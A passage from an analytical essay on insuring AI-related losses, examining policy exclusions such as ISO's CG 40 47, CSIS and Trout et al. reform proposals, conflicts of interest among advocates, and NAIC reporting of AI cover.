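Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses they can't currently insure, such as those caused by a failure at an AI model provider. This would suit AI developers quite well. Developers already limit what they owe customers to about a year's fees, so a business hit by such a failure could have no insurance for the loss and recover little from the developer.

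There is no evidence that the developers' staff asked for this. Insurers have their own reason to want it, because they fear correlated losses. The same plan raises the possibility of a mutual insurer for developers and special liability rules for catastrophes, which could cost OpenAI and Anthropic a lot of money. Developers would gain influence in another way, because under the plan insurers would work with them to track how policyholders use AI and monitor their safeguards.

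Fathom has a similar interest in licensed verifiers. It promotes them, and it openly funded the CSIS report that recommends them. The report also cites AIUC's plan as part of a "remarkable consensus" in favor of a database of AI incidents. Where it introduces the plan, it names the insurers, broker, AI companies and research group behind it, but not Fathom. Some of the agreement therefore comes from organizations that work together. The database is still a good idea, and Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers can regulate AI, also support mandatory reporting.

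The people who know most about insuring AI are mostly the people who sell that insurance, and a standard they write will probably favor the kind of testing they offer, even if they act in good faith. Underwriters Laboratories, which AIUC often cites as a precedent, also depended on insurers' money, but it tested products and left others to sell the policies.

### Would the proposed reforms help?

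CSIS wants the NAIC to convene state commissioners, with advice from federal agencies, before ISO finishes the AI agent exclusions it is considering. The group would recommend how broad exclusions should be and could suggest exceptions for harms such as bodily injury. ISO made a similar exception in one of its 2014 data breach endorsements. If CG 40 47 had such an exception, the contractor's insurer would still pay the shopper hurt by the falling canopy.

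The recommendation would need no new law, but it wouldn't bind any state. It would mainly help by giving busy examiners a short list of things to object to. The group would need to hear from injured people as well as insurers and brokers, which CSIS doesn't propose. Surplus lines insurers could ignore the group's advice because they generally don't file their forms.

The group would also compile a national map of what insurers have excluded. CSIS says no institution has one and the overall picture "exists nowhere", but this overlooks Trades Coverage and Insuraviews, which already collect filings across the country. A public map would still be useful because customers could read it for free, but it would show only which forms insurers can use, not which policies contain them.

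The group's third task would be to set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each kind of policy covers AI, excludes it or covers it silently, although cover is no longer silent once an insurer has declared it. Trout and colleagues similarly suggest that the British regulator and Lloyd's set a date for ending silent AI cover, as Lloyd's did for cyber.

CSIS supports this proposal with a February 2026 ruling in Delaware that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend the company against thousands of claims over social media addiction. The example is weak because the claims were about how Meta designed its platforms, and a statement about AI would probably not have clarified whether Meta's policies covered them.

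A duty to declare could also hurt the customers it aims to protect. The roofer whose policy doesn't mention AI is probably covered for AI losses now. An insurer that must either promise to pay for those losses or exclude them may well exclude them, and CSIS accepts that some will. CSIS expects customers who can see the gap to demand cover and insurers to sell it, as happened with cyber insurance, but the roofer could be uninsured for AI losses for years in the meantime.

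A state could reduce this danger by making AI cover the default. An exclusion would have no effect unless the insurer stated it in plain language on the first page of the policy. Another small change, to the certificate that contractors show their customers, could matter more. If ACORD, the insurance standards organization that publishes the certificate, added a box for AI exclusions, general contractors and project owners would learn that a firm's policy includes CG 40 47 before hiring it.

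Better reporting may be both the least ambitious reform and the most useful. Trout and colleagues suggest that the NAIC encourage or require insurers to report how much AI cover they sell, including the number of policies, the premiums and the share of premiums that goes to claims. The reports should also count policies that exclude AI, which insurers could find by searching their records for form numbers. The NAIC has collected comparable figures on cyber insurance every year since 2016. Those figures include surplus lines insurers, so an AI version could count many of the policies that the filing records miss.
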